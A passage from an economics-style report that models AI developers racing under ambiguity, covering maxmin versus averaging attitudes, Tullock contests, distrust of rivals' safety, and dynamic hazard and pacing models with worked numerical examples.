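Ambiguity aversion makes developers more careful in an intense race and less careful in a gentle one. It also makes them unresponsive to changes in w. A regulator that reduced w from 0.4 to 0.1 would move averaging developers from no effort to full effort, but maxmin developers would stay at 0.5. Staying there is hard to defend at w = 0.1, because full effort would remove all the danger if AI is controllable, and developers would lose little by it if AI isn't.

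The smooth rule avoids such extremes. With a logarithmic φ and w = 0.3, both developers choose 0.17, between the averaging and maxmin answers.

Gopalkrishnan and Varma (2014), in *Playing games in an uncertain world*, give an example with one player and no AI. The player doesn't know which of two games it is in. Option A gives a payoff of 1 in the first game and 3 in the second, while option B gives 2 in the first and 0 in the second. If the player knew which game it was in, it could do no better than to pick one option outright. If it doesn't know and judges by the worst case, its best plan is to pick each option with probability 1/2, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5 in both games.

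They also prove that games of this kind always have an equilibrium if players may randomise. One of their proofs gives every player an imaginary opponent, who chooses which game is real and wants that player to do badly. To keep the developer at 0.5 in the race with crossing candidates, the imaginary opponent must make AI controllable with probability 0.7 when w = 0.3, but only 0.23 when w = 0.1. An observer who assumed that the developers were averaging would infer these probabilities from their behaviour, and might conclude that competition had changed what they believed about AI, even though their information was the same in both cases.

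### When only one developer is pessimistic

If a rival becomes more careful, a developer wins more often. Its own safety then matters in more cases, while an extra unit of safety effort still lowers its chance of winning by the same 0.3. The developer therefore becomes more careful too. Economists call choices that reinforce each other strategic complements.

With D unknown and k = 1, an averaging developer's best reply to a rival's effort s is 0.33 + s/2, and a maxmin developer's is 0.50 + s/2. If both developers average, each chooses 0.67. If developer 1 then switches to maxmin, it raises its effort to 0.83. Developer 2 still averages but replies with 0.75, developer 1 replies with 0.88, and so on until their efforts converge to 0.89 for developer 1 and 0.78 for developer 2.

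The pessimist now wins only 47 per cent of the time. But if the two values of D are equally likely, the probability of disaster falls from 0.17 to 0.09. The pessimist's expected payoff then rises from 0.42 to 0.44, and its rival's to 0.47. The rival gains more because it benefits from the pessimist's caution and also wins more often.

When k is unknown, reinforcement works in the other direction, lowering effort. If one developer uses maxmin and the other averages, the maxmin developer stops making any effort and its rival cuts its own from 0.24 to 0.12. An optimist can also lower a pessimist's effort. When D is unknown, a developer that assumes the worst case chooses 0.72 against a rival that assumes the best, far below the full effort it would make against another pessimist. The optimist chooses 0.44 and wins 58 per cent of the time.

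The reinforcement can fail when there are more than two laboratories. In Gan's model, each laboratory has some value that it keeps whether or not it wins the commercial prize. When one of N otherwise identical laboratories slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times this value, and speed up if it is less. With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so they always reinforce each other, as in the worked model. With three laboratories, the prize must be more than three times this value for rivals to slow down too, and with four, more than eight times.

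The number of laboratories matters because Gan uses a logistic contest, in which a head start helps a laboratory most when its chance of winning is about one-half. In a race between two equal laboratories, each already has that chance. With three or more, each starts below one-half, so when one shows restraint, the others gain more from extra speed than before. They also have more to lose in a catastrophe, and the size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. Gan's baseline has three laboratories and a prize exactly three times the other value, so a small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on the others. A large slowdown makes them slow down too, but by less.

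Reinforcement can also leave developers with two possible outcomes. When D = 0.5 and the unknown threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, averaging developers who think every threshold equally likely have only one equilibrium, in which both choose 0.77. Maxmin developers behave as if they knew the threshold was 0.9, so they have one equilibrium in which both choose 0.9 and another in which neither makes any effort. Ambiguity aversion here makes the outcome depend on whether the developers trust each other.

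In a market example from Crespi and colleagues, two identical firms decide how much to produce. Without ambiguity there is one equilibrium, in which they produce the same amount. When the firms judge by the worst case (the maxmin rule), there can be several equilibria, including some in which one firm produces more than the other. *Ambiguity aversion as a route to randomness in a duopoly game* (2023) shows that the output of two maxmin firms can also follow a chaotic path over time.

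In both models, a firm's worst case changes as output changes, so its best reply to a rival can rise over one range and fall over another. This can't happen in the race with e = 1 if the candidates are straight lines and effort never does harm, because the rival's effort changes a developer's chance of winning but not which candidate is its worst case. Each extra unit of effort by one developer then leads the other to add at most half a unit, so repeated best replies converge to a single equilibrium. With lower enmity, a developer also cares whether its rival's system is safe, so its worst case may depend on both efforts if the candidates cross.

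### How much depends on straight lines

When two developers make equal efforts, the straight-line contest affects the condition only through how much a small change in effort alters the chance of winning. A logistic curve with the same slope at that point gives the same condition, although one must also check that neither developer would gain from a large change. In other contests, the effect of a small change depends on how much effort both developers are already making. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, for example, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so losing a little performance lowers that chance more when both developers have little of it. Such a contest would change the efforts in the tables but normally not the direction in which they move, because the ratio q′/q would still determine whether the worst candidate calls for more effort or less.

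The result for unknown baseline danger also holds when the survival function isn't linear. If the probability of disaster is D multiplied by any function that falls as effort rises, the ratio q′/q increases with D, so pessimism about D makes developers more careful. The results for background risk in the race are equally general.

The result for unknown effectiveness is fragile. Suppose the probability of disaster is again 0.5 × exp(−as), where a measures how quickly precautions work. With w = 0.3 and e = 1 as before, developers who know a choose s = 0.29 when a = 1, 0.37 when a = 3 and 0.22 when a = 10. Effort is highest at the middle value because precautions that barely work aren't worth a lost chance of winning, and a small amount of very effective precautions removes most of the danger.

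| What developers don't know | Effort when both average | Effort when both use maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| a is 1 or 3 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| a is 10 or 3 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

In both rows, maxmin developers assume that precautions work as badly as they might. Developers who were unsure whether precautions work at all therefore put less effort into them, while those who were only unsure whether precautions work well or extremely well put in more, because they no longer rely on a small effort being enough.

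Gan's calibration shows the same pattern in a much more detailed model. There, the safety yield measures how much a laboratory learns about preventing catastrophe from a month of safety research. At the baseline yield, racing laboratories put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research. If the yield is a quarter higher, they put in 61 per cent, because they have less danger left to remove by slowing down. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 per cent to 66 per cent, but it would have fallen to 63 per cent if they had stayed at 50. If the yield is lower than the baseline, they learn too little from delay to make it worthwhile, and they race at the model's limit of 95 per cent. A group of maxmin laboratories would act on the lowest yield they thought possible. They would race at or near that limit if they thought the yield might be well below the baseline, but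 would stay at 50 per cent if they were sure it was at least the baseline and unsure only how much higher.

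## Ambiguity about rivals and the results of contest theory

Developers may be as unsure about each other as they are about the technology. A laboratory may not know how careful or capable a rival is, or whether the rival's system would be safe if it won. Economists have studied this kind of uncertainty mainly in contests, where people spend money or effort to win a prize and don't recover what they spent if they lose.

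### The Tullock contest

The standard model takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, who set it out in 1980. It works like a raffle: each contestant's chance of winning is its own spending divided by everybody's spending. If two contestants spend x₁ and x₂ on a prize worth V, the first one's expected payoff is

V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

For the first contestant, spending a little more brings a benefit of V × x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² per unit, and each unit costs 1. If both spend the same amount x, the benefit is V/(4x), which equals the cost when x is V/4, so each spends V/4 in equilibrium. For a prize of 100, each spends 25, and together they spend half the prize's value. With n contestants, each spends V(n − 1)/n², so five contestants would spend 16 each, or 80 in total.

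A contestant's best reply first rises and then falls as its rival spends more. When the prize is 100, the best reply is to spend 9 against a rival who spends 1, 25 against one who spends 25, 9 against one who spends 81, and nothing against one who spends 100. Extra spending helps most in a close contest, because a contestant far ahead doesn't need it and one far behind would probably waste it.

### Doubts about what a rival will do

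*Contests with Ambiguity* (Kelsey and Melkonyan, 2018) studies contestants who are unsure how much their rivals will spend. Kelsey and Melkonyan think such doubts are likely in patent races, where there is little precedent and the outcome depends on new technology and other people's ideas.

Each contestant has a best estimate of its rivals' spending but doesn't fully trust it. It therefore also considers the least they might spend, which is its best case, and the most they might spend, which is its worst. It judges its chance of winning with a spending of x as

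(1 − δ) × p(x, expected) + δ × [(1 − α) × p(x, least) + α × p(x, most)],

where p is the chance of winning against each level of rival spending. The degree of ambiguity, δ, is how little the contestant trusts its estimate. Pessimism, α, plays the same role as in alpha-maxmin, from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist.

In what Kelsey and Melkonyan call an equilibrium under ambiguity, every contestant does the best it can by this measure, and every best estimate is correct, though the contestants still doubt their estimates. One could object that people in such an unfamiliar contest would not reach an equilibrium at all. Kelsey and Melkonyan reply that keeping the equilibrium isolates the effect of ambiguity, since nothing else in the model has changed. They also suggest that people could reach an equilibrium by adjusting to each other step by step, but concede that the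 standard proof of this doesn't cover contests.

With two equal contestants, ambiguity always reduces spending, whether they are optimists or pessimists. Suppose the prize is 100, δ is 0.3, and each thinks the other might spend anything from 5 to 100. By Kelsey and Melkonyan's formula, two complete optimists or two complete pessimists would spend about 22 each, compared with 25 without ambiguity. An optimist gives extra weight to the chance that its rival spends little and it wins easily, while a pessimist gives extra weight to the chance that its rival spends so much that it loses anyway. Spending more wouldn't help much in either case.

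If only one of the two contestants becomes more doubtful, both spend less. The doubtful contestant cuts its spending more, so its rival wins more often.

Optimism can increase spending when there are more than two contestants. In an equal contest between five, each faces the combined spending of the other four and has a 20 per cent chance of winning. An optimist who thinks the others might spend a quarter of the usual amount sees an even contest, in which extra spending raises the chance of winning by more. In one of Kelsey and Melkonyan's examples, five contestants compete for a prize of 10, and each thinks that each of the others might spend between 0.5 and 10. Without ambiguity, each would spend 1.6. With δ at 0.5, their formula gives about 1.7 if α is 0.3 and about 1.0 if α is 0.9.

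The number of contestants also matters. In another example, the prize is 100 and each rival might spend between 5 and 100. Contestants with α = 0.1 overspend if there are between 4 and 16 of them, while those with α = 0.4 overspend only if there are between 5 and 9. In a large enough field, ambiguity reduces spending even among optimists. The degree of ambiguity in these equal contests changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

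### Does optimism explain overbidding?

In laboratory contests, people usually spend much more than the equilibrium amount. Kelsey and Melkonyan report that in some experiments the average participant lost money. Spending also varies far more between participants than the theory predicts. Both facts make sense if many participants are optimists and others are pessimists. In an example with five contestants who would each spend 8 in equilibrium without ambiguity, the more optimistic contestants spend more than 8 and the more pessimistic spend less.

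The explanation doesn't cover contests between two equals, where the model predicts underspending. A 2015 experiment by Godoy and others gives that prediction some support. Pairs of participants spent less when they chose at the same time than when the second could see what the first had done, and choosing at the same time presumably leaves more doubt about the rival.

Overspending also has simpler explanations, such as enjoyment of winning, spite and mistakes. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019) compared a typical laboratory contest with a raffle that used actual tickets and had the same odds. Participants in the raffle started with significantly lower bids and moved faster towards the best replies, both when the experiment was run at a university on one continent and when it was run at a university on another. Tickets make the odds easier to understand but do not reveal what other people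 will do, so at least part of the overspending seems to come from confusion and not from optimism about rivals. Kelsey and Melkonyan, who knew of an earlier version of this work, answer that the effect of confusion would probably only rise or only fall with the number of contestants, whereas the effect they describe is largest for middling numbers. An experiment that varied the number of contestants could test this.

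### Costs that only the winner bears

Competing AI developers cannot recover the money they spend on computing power, whether they win or lose, as in a Tullock contest. In the worked model, however, a developer that cuts corners on safety bears the consequences only if it wins, because its own unsafe system does no harm if it loses.

This changes the effect of pessimism. Take the worked model with D = 0.5, k = 1, w = 0.3 and e = 1, and give both developers the doubts that Kelsey and Melkonyan describe, with δ = 0.3. The best case for a developer is now that its rival makes full safety effort and is therefore slow, and the worst case is that its rival makes none. (These figures, like the others from the worked model below, are this report's own illustrations.)

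| Attitude to doubts about the rival | Spending in a two-player Tullock contest (prize of 100) | Safety effort in the worked race |
|---|---|---|
| No doubts | 25 | 0.67 |
| Complete optimist | 22 | 0.74 |
| Complete pessimist | 22 | 0.51 |

In the Tullock contest, optimism and pessimism both make competition less intense. In the race, optimism makes developers more careful and pessimism makes them less careful. A contestant that fears it is far behind spends less, but a developer with the same fear takes less care, because it will probably lose and its own safety will seldom matter. A logistic curve with the same slope at a tie gives almost the same efforts as the straight-line contest, 0.75 for the optimists and 0.55 for the pessimists, so the straight-line form isn't responsible for this result.

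The closest match among standard contests is a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and only the winner pays. Armstrong and colleagues' race is such an auction when enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability c. The capability is the object's value to the bidder, the score c − s is the bid, and the safety level s is the value the winner has left after paying.

Chen, Katuscak and Ozdenoren (2007) ran first-price auctions in the laboratory and found that people bid less when they didn't know the distribution of the other bidders' valuations. They point out that people who like ambiguity would behave this way. If AI developers did the same, not knowing how capable their rivals were would make them more careful. But the bidders had only a little money at stake, and people may be less hopeful when a rival could beat them to a powerful technology.

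Ambiguity has a different effect in auctions where even the losers pay their bids. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* compares ambiguity-averse bidders with bidders who maximise expected utility. The ambiguity-averse bidders bid less if they value the prize little and more if they value it highly. These auctions resemble the market for chips and engineers more than they resemble decisions about safety. The result suggests that doubts about rivals could widen the gap in spending between the most committed companies and the rest.

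Sometimes a contest organiser creates ambiguity on purpose. Feng (2024), in *Ambiguous persuasion in contests*, considers a contest between two maxmin players, one of whom has a private type, such as its ability. Before the contest, the organiser commits to a way of informing the other player about that type, and may choose one whose messages have no clear probabilities. The organiser gets the most effort either by creating ambiguity in this way or by revealing nothing, depending on the other player's initial beliefs. Feng also gives the exact condition under which ambiguous messages produce more effort than the best messages with known probabilities. A government that wanted companies to race could use vague reports about a foreign rival in the same way. A government that wanted them to be careful would need a different design, since Feng's is meant to intensify the contest.

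### When the prize itself is ambiguous

Contestants may also be unsure what winning is worth. *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes* (Deck, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) separates two effects of this ambiguity. The direct effect is that a contestant changes its spending because it doesn't know the value of the prize. The indirect effect is that the contestant responds to its rival, which faces the same ambiguity and changes its spending too.

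A contestant's own ambiguity aversion and its rival's can have opposite effects on its spending. Suppose two people compete in a Tullock contest for a prize worth somewhere between 60 and 140. If both act on the average of 100, each spends 25. A maxmin contestant acts as if the prize were 60, and cuts its spending to 13.7 if its rival still spends 25. If the rival also follows maxmin and spends less, the contest is closer, so the first contestant raises its spending to 15, which is what both spend in equilibrium.

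Deck and colleagues tested their model in a laboratory. They measured each participant's attitudes to risk and ambiguity, and compared investment in contests for certain prizes, for a prize with known odds and for an ambiguous prize. Participants invested significantly less for the ambiguous prize than for the one with known odds. Deck and colleagues also split the change in investment from a certain prize to an ambiguous one into the effects of adding risk and adding ambiguity. Both effects were significant and worked in opposite directions, so since ambiguity lowered investment, risk must have raised it.

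Under the averaging result, people should invest equally for a risky prize and an ambiguous one if they expect the same average amount from each. The experiment is evidence that they don't, unless participants guessed that the ambiguous prize would be smaller. However, when Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025) gave people choices with no rival, in which some of the sums of money were unknown, participants disliked risk but liked this kind of ambiguity. People may therefore be more hopeful about an unknown prize when they face it alone than when they must compete for it.

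In an AI race, winning is worth only q(s), the chance of survival, so the prize is ambiguous to developers who don't know q. A pessimist would then treat the prize as small and compete less hard, which in a race means putting more effort into safety. This happens in the worked model when the baseline danger is unknown, or when a background risk subtracts an unknown amount from everyone's chance of survival.

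But spending in a Tullock contest affects only who wins, whereas a developer's safety effort also affects the size of this prize. When the effectiveness of safety effort is what's unknown, a pessimistic developer thinks both that the prize is small and that it can do little to enlarge it. With two such developers, effort fell from 0.24 to zero even though the prize was just as ambiguous.

Even when developers can't affect the size of the prize, a smaller prize may not slow them down. Tullock contestants spend money, which keeps its value when the prize shrinks, so a smaller prize always makes them spend less. A racing developer gains speed by accepting a lower chance of survival, which is why its effort didn't change when a background risk multiplied every chance of survival by the same factor.

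The loser of an AI race, unlike the loser of an ordinary contest, is also exposed to the ambiguity. In *Tournaments as a Response to Ambiguity Aversion in Incentive Contracts*, Kellner studies employees who don't know how their work translates into output. He finds that their dislike of ambiguity makes a tournament more attractive to the employer. If identical employees behave alike, each has the same chance of winning however work translates into output, so the tournament protects them from the ambiguity. Two identical developers in a race also know they each have an even chance of winning, but they still don't know how likely the race is to end in a disaster that kills everyone.

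### Distrusting a rival's safety

So far both developers have had the same doubts about both systems. A developer may, however, trust its own safety estimate and not its rival's. It has run its own tests, seen the results and met the people responsible, but it may know its rival's system only from published reports.

Suppose each developer knows its own survival function, and both make the same effort s. Each thinks, however, that its rival's system would survive with probability λ × q(s), where λ = 1 is correct and λ = 0 means that a rival's victory would certainly end in disaster. An increase in safety effort still brings a benefit of q′(s)/2. What the developer loses with each unit of winning probability is now the difference between a safe win and the outcome it expects if the rival wins, or q(s) − (1 − e) × λ × q(s). The equilibrium condition becomes

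q′(s)/q(s) = 2w × [1 − λ(1 − e)].

The expression in square brackets replaces e in the earlier condition, so distrust affects behaviour in the same way as greater enmity. A developer that thinks its rival will fail acts as it would against an enemy, even if it would welcome the rival's success.

The table gives the results for D = 0.5, k = 1 and w = 0.5. The first pair of columns has e = 0.8, and the second has e = 0.4, the example value Bova and colleagues use.

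| What each believes about the other's chance of survival | Effort (e = 0.8) | Probability of disaster | Effort (e = 0.4) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct figure (λ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the correct figure (λ = 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Zero (λ = 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Distrust reduces precautions most when developers would otherwise gain a lot from a rival's safe win. At e = 0.4, it turns a race with full precautions into one with none. At e = 0.8, developers don't gain much from a rival's safe win anyway, and at e = 1 they gain nothing, so distrust makes no difference. This is a problem for proposals such as the windfall clause, which make losing less painful by sharing the winner's profits, because a developer that expects its rival to cause a disaster doesn't expect there to be any profits to share.

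Ambiguity about the rival leads to the same result even if neither developer firmly believes the other is careless. Suppose each developer thinks λ could be anything from 0 to 1. Developers who give all these values equal weight act as if λ were 0.5, and with e = 0.8 each makes an effort of 0.11. A maxmin developer acts as if λ were 0 and makes no effort.

Pessimism therefore speeds the race here, although it slowed the race when developers shared the same fear about the baseline danger. With w = 0.5 and e = 0.8, suppose maxmin developers think D might be 0.4 or 0.6. If they have this doubt about the technology as a whole, both act as if every system had D = 0.6, and effort rises from 0.25 to 0.58. If each is sure that its own system's D is 0.5 and is unsure only whether its rival's is 0.4 or 0.6, effort falls to 0.21. Effort rises in the first case because fear about the technology makes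 winning less attractive. It falls in the second because fear about a rival makes losing less attractive, so each developer is more willing to cut corners to avoid losing.

One distrustful developer is enough to make both less careful. If developer 1 assumes its rival will fail (λ = 0) and developer 2 judges correctly, developer 1's effort falls from 0.25 to 0.07 and developer 2's to 0.14. Developer 2's effort falls, even though it trusts its rival's estimate of the danger, because it has to compete with a rival that is now in more of a hurry.

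### Rivals of unknown capability

The literature on AI races has paid more attention to a different doubt about rivals, which is how capable they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states' uncertainty about their competitors' capabilities in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model extends that of Armstrong and colleagues to races in which the strongest performer does not always win. A logistic contest determines which of two states wins, and its decisiveness parameter m sets how much a small lead in performance matters.

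They compare the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues, and also find that a race is at least as safe when neither state knows any capabilities as when each knows only its own. A state that knows it is weak takes more risk, whereas one that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In an example with high enmity (0.9), public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6. At a tie, this threshold corresponds to w = 1.5 in the worked model, three times the value used for the distrustful developers above. So Armstrong and colleagues' warning that public knowledge can be more dangerous applies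 mainly to races in which a tiny lead nearly decides the outcome.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's safety affects the risk of disaster, since a state may run dangerous tests before it loses. This makes the race riskier, because each state benefits less from its own care and relies more on the other's. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows either side's capabilities, two states that contribute equally to overall safety each make only 55 per cent of the safety effort they would make if only the winner's safety counted (as long as that effort is below the maximum).

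All of this concerns risk, not ambiguity. The states don't know each other's capabilities, but they know the range of possible values and how likely each one is. They also know exactly how the probability of disaster depends on their safety effort.

The historical cases in the paper don't fit these assumptions as well. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build up its own force. When it learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to illustrate how a state that thinks it is behind takes more risk when capabilities are private. But American planners had no reliable odds for the size of the Soviet force, and such a large overestimate looks more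 like pessimism under ambiguity. The case also concerns how quickly weapons were built, and there is little evidence on how much safety either side gave up.

Decisiveness may also be unknown. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could have known how far extra work would advance a country's bomb programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a period of low decisiveness and suggest that American safety precautions weakened once the estimates narrowed. Their model assumes that both states know how decisive the race is, and the paper leaves the case in which states have private beliefs about decisiveness to future research.

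In the worked model, ambiguity about decisiveness can keep developers at whatever effort they have already reached. Suppose D = 0.5, k = 1 and e = 1, and w could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4. Developers who average with equal weights act as if w were 0.35, and both choose an effort of 0.43. For two maxmin developers, any common effort between 0.25 and 0.67 is an equilibrium. A developer considering more effort fears that w is 0.4 and that it will fall far behind. A developer considering less effort fears that w is 0.3 and that it will gain too little speed to justify the danger. Each therefore keeps its effort unchanged, so two pairs of developers with the same doubts and technology could settle at very different levels of safety.

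## Unknown danger in races that unfold over time

In the models so far, developers choose only once how careful to be. Real developers work for years, can slow down or stop, and learn a little about the danger from every month without a disaster. Being able to change pace and to learn both matter when developers don't know how dangerous the technology is.

### Hazards and hidden thresholds

Models of races that unfold over time usually represent the danger as a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. If the hazard is a constant h, the probability of making x units of progress without a disaster is e^(−hx). With h = 0.5, this probability is 61 per cent for one unit and 37 per cent for two.

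A known hazard amounts to an unknown threshold with known odds. Suppose disaster strikes when the technology reaches some level that nobody can see in advance. If F(x) is the probability that this level is x or lower, and f(x) is the slope of F, the hazard at x is

f(x)/(1 − F(x)).

For example, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the hazard is 0.1 at the start. A developer that has safely reached 5 faces a hazard of 0.2, because the threshold must lie in the remaining half. A constant hazard means that the threshold has an exponential distribution, so its average distance ahead is the same however far the developer has come.

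Developers in these models may therefore not know where the disaster lies, but they know the probability of each possible location, so they face risk rather than ambiguity.

### When racing firms stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) with this exchange and ask how far two firms would go without an agreement.

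In the model, each firm improves its technology at the same constant speed until it stops, and it can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it lasts only while that firm is still developing. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

After its rival has stopped, a firm that continues risks a disaster that would destroy all its future profits. A hazard of 0.3 therefore costs it 30 per cent of their expected value per unit of progress. If progress also raises its profits at a rate of 0.4, the firm should continue. It stops when the hazard reaches the rate of profit growth.

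This rule puts an upper limit on how far the race can go. The limit is the first point at which a firm level with its rival would want to stop if it assumed the rival would go no further. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and has no reason to continue. Both firms know this, so neither needs to fear that stopping will leave it behind, and no equilibrium goes past that point. The race also has a lower limit, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the start.

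The two limits can be far apart. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about 49 per cent with each unit of progress. With a moderate advantage for the leader (γ = 1 in the paper), their formulas give a lower limit of 1.9 units and an upper limit of 3.5. The probability of a disaster before the race stops is 44 per cent if it stops at the lower limit and 78 per cent if it stops at the upper. Firms may therefore accept a very large risk even when they know the odds and can see each other stop.

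The upper limit also depends on firms learning quickly that a rival has stopped. In another example, with a constant hazard of 1, both firms would stop immediately if they could observe each other perfectly. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until a disaster occurs.

Faster news doesn't always help when firms distrust each other. With the same numbers, suppose each firm thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both can stop immediately in equilibrium if news takes 2 units of time on average. If it takes 1.25 units, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about 0.8 units, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by stopping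 first and relying on a sensible rival to follow.

### What survival teaches

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the hazard, and it never falls as technology advances. If firms don't know the hazard, their estimate of it can fall even when the true hazard is constant.

Suppose the hazard is either 0.1 or 0.9, and two firms give these values equal weight, so their expected hazard starts at 0.5. (This example and the later calculations with unknown hazards are this report's own.) Their chance of surviving two units of progress is 82 per cent if the hazard is 0.1 and 17 per cent if it is 0.9. After two units without a disaster, they should therefore lower the weight on 0.9 from a half to about a sixth, which lowers their expected hazard to 0.23.

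More generally, the expected hazard changes at a rate equal to

(average slope of the candidate hazards) − (variance of the candidate hazards).

The expected hazard rises if the danger grows quickly with capability and the candidates are close together, and falls if they are far apart and fairly flat. In the example, the variance at the start is 0.16, so if both candidates also rose by 0.2 with each unit of progress, the expected hazard would rise despite what the firms learned. Surviving many weak systems teaches a developer little if stronger systems may be much more dangerous.

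When the expected hazard falls, a firm may want to continue through a period that looks too dangerous. Suppose progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.4 and the firm discounts future profits at a rate of 0.5. The table gives the value of the firm's future profits if its rival has stopped, as a multiple of the firm's current rate of profit.

| What the firm believes | Stop now | Never stop |
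|---|---|---|
| The hazard is 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| The hazard is 0.1 or 0.9, with equal odds | 2 | 3 |

The average hazard at the start is 0.5 whether or not the hazard is known. When it is known, a firm would stop if its rival did, so both stop immediately. When it is unknown, a firm would continue even if its rival stopped. Its expected hazard is higher than its rate of profit growth at first, but if it survives the first 0.64 units of progress, its expected hazard falls below 0.4 and keeps falling. Since neither firm can get the other to stop by stopping first, both race forever and a disaster is eventually certain.

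The averaging result implies that the firms could treat the average of the two survival curves, e^(−0.1x) and e^(−0.9x), as the true curve. But the average curve's hazard falls as x rises, so Fudenberg and Koh's limits no longer apply.

By contrast, maxmin firms stop at once if they consider every weighting of the two hazards possible, including certainty that the hazard is 0.9. No amount of survival can rule out that worst case, so they act as if the hazard were 0.9. If they had initially considered only weights on 0.9 between one-quarter and three-quarters, survival would gradually reassure them too, and their worst-case hazard would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 after two units.

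So maxmin firms that allow every weighting are safer here, but only because they don't learn. If the hazard is 0.1, they never find out, and they give up profits that would have been worth the risk to them.

### Pacing with the speed of safety research

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to pace the frontier, that is, to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which examines when two profit-maximising firms would do this without government intervention.

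Firms in this model can slow down, pause and start again. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that people know how to handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is less than the firms' maximum speed of 1. There is no hazard while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, which may grow with the firm's distance from the threshold. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous technology already exists.

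Each firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's rises, with α greater than β. It discounts future profits at a rate r. If both firms start at the safety threshold and the hazard above it is constant at h, the value of their future profits, again as a multiple of current profit, is

- 1/(r − α + β + h) if both race at full speed forever
- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever, moving at the speed of safety research.

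Racing makes profits grow faster, but they may end at any moment. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below this cutoff, the firms can't keep pacing. A firm that races alone from the threshold is always the leader, so it faces the same hazard as if both were racing. It also earns at least as much, because its rival is no further ahead than in a joint race. A firm can therefore get at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does, and below the cutoff that is more than pacing is worth.

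Racing by every firm stops being an equilibrium when h exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. A racing firm spends 1/(1 − g) units of time above the threshold for each unit of capability it gains over a firm that paces. A leader that gives up one unit of capability therefore reduces its total hazard by h/(1 − g) and its profit growth by α. Above the cutoff, the reduction in hazard is larger, so the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

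In one of their examples, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.

| Known hazard above the safety threshold | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, and no permanent pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above 1 | Pacing is possible, but racing by both firms at all times is not |

These numbers look less extreme in annual terms. If the firms discount profits at 10 per cent a year, one unit of time is 30 years, so a hazard of 0.6 is 2 per cent a year.

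In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead could wait at the safety threshold for its rival to catch up. If the rival would then pace too, waiting makes both firms permanently safe. If the rival would race on, waiting is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing immediately.

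Hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain in the model. If a firm can't see how capable its rival's internal models are until the rival deploys them, the rival can cheat and build up a lead before anyone notices. With a known hazard of 0.6, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay in noticing is at most 0.088 units, or about 2.6 years at the same discount rate.

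### Pacing when firms don't know the hazard

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2. The average is still 0.6, and firms that know the hazard is 0.6 can sustain pacing. But joint racing is worth 0.500 if the hazard is 0 and 0.313 if it is 1.2, for an average of 0.406.

| What firms believe and how they judge it | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazard of 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 |
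| Hazard of 0 or 1.2, averaging | 0.406 | 0.400 |
| Hazard of 0 or 1.2, smooth ambiguity with logarithmic φ | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| Hazard of 0 or 1.2, maxmin | 0.313 | 0.400 |

Either averaging firm can guarantee itself at least 0.406 by racing alone, so permanent joint pacing fails. The firms take the bad case into account, but the good case outweighs it. Compared with a known hazard of 0.6, racing is worth 0.072 less to them if the hazard is 1.2 but 0.115 more if it is 0, because their profits then keep growing with nothing to end them. Any uncertainty about a constant hazard raises the average value of racing. With two equally likely values averaging 0.6, this increase rules out permanent joint pacing once each value is more than about 0.51 from the mean.

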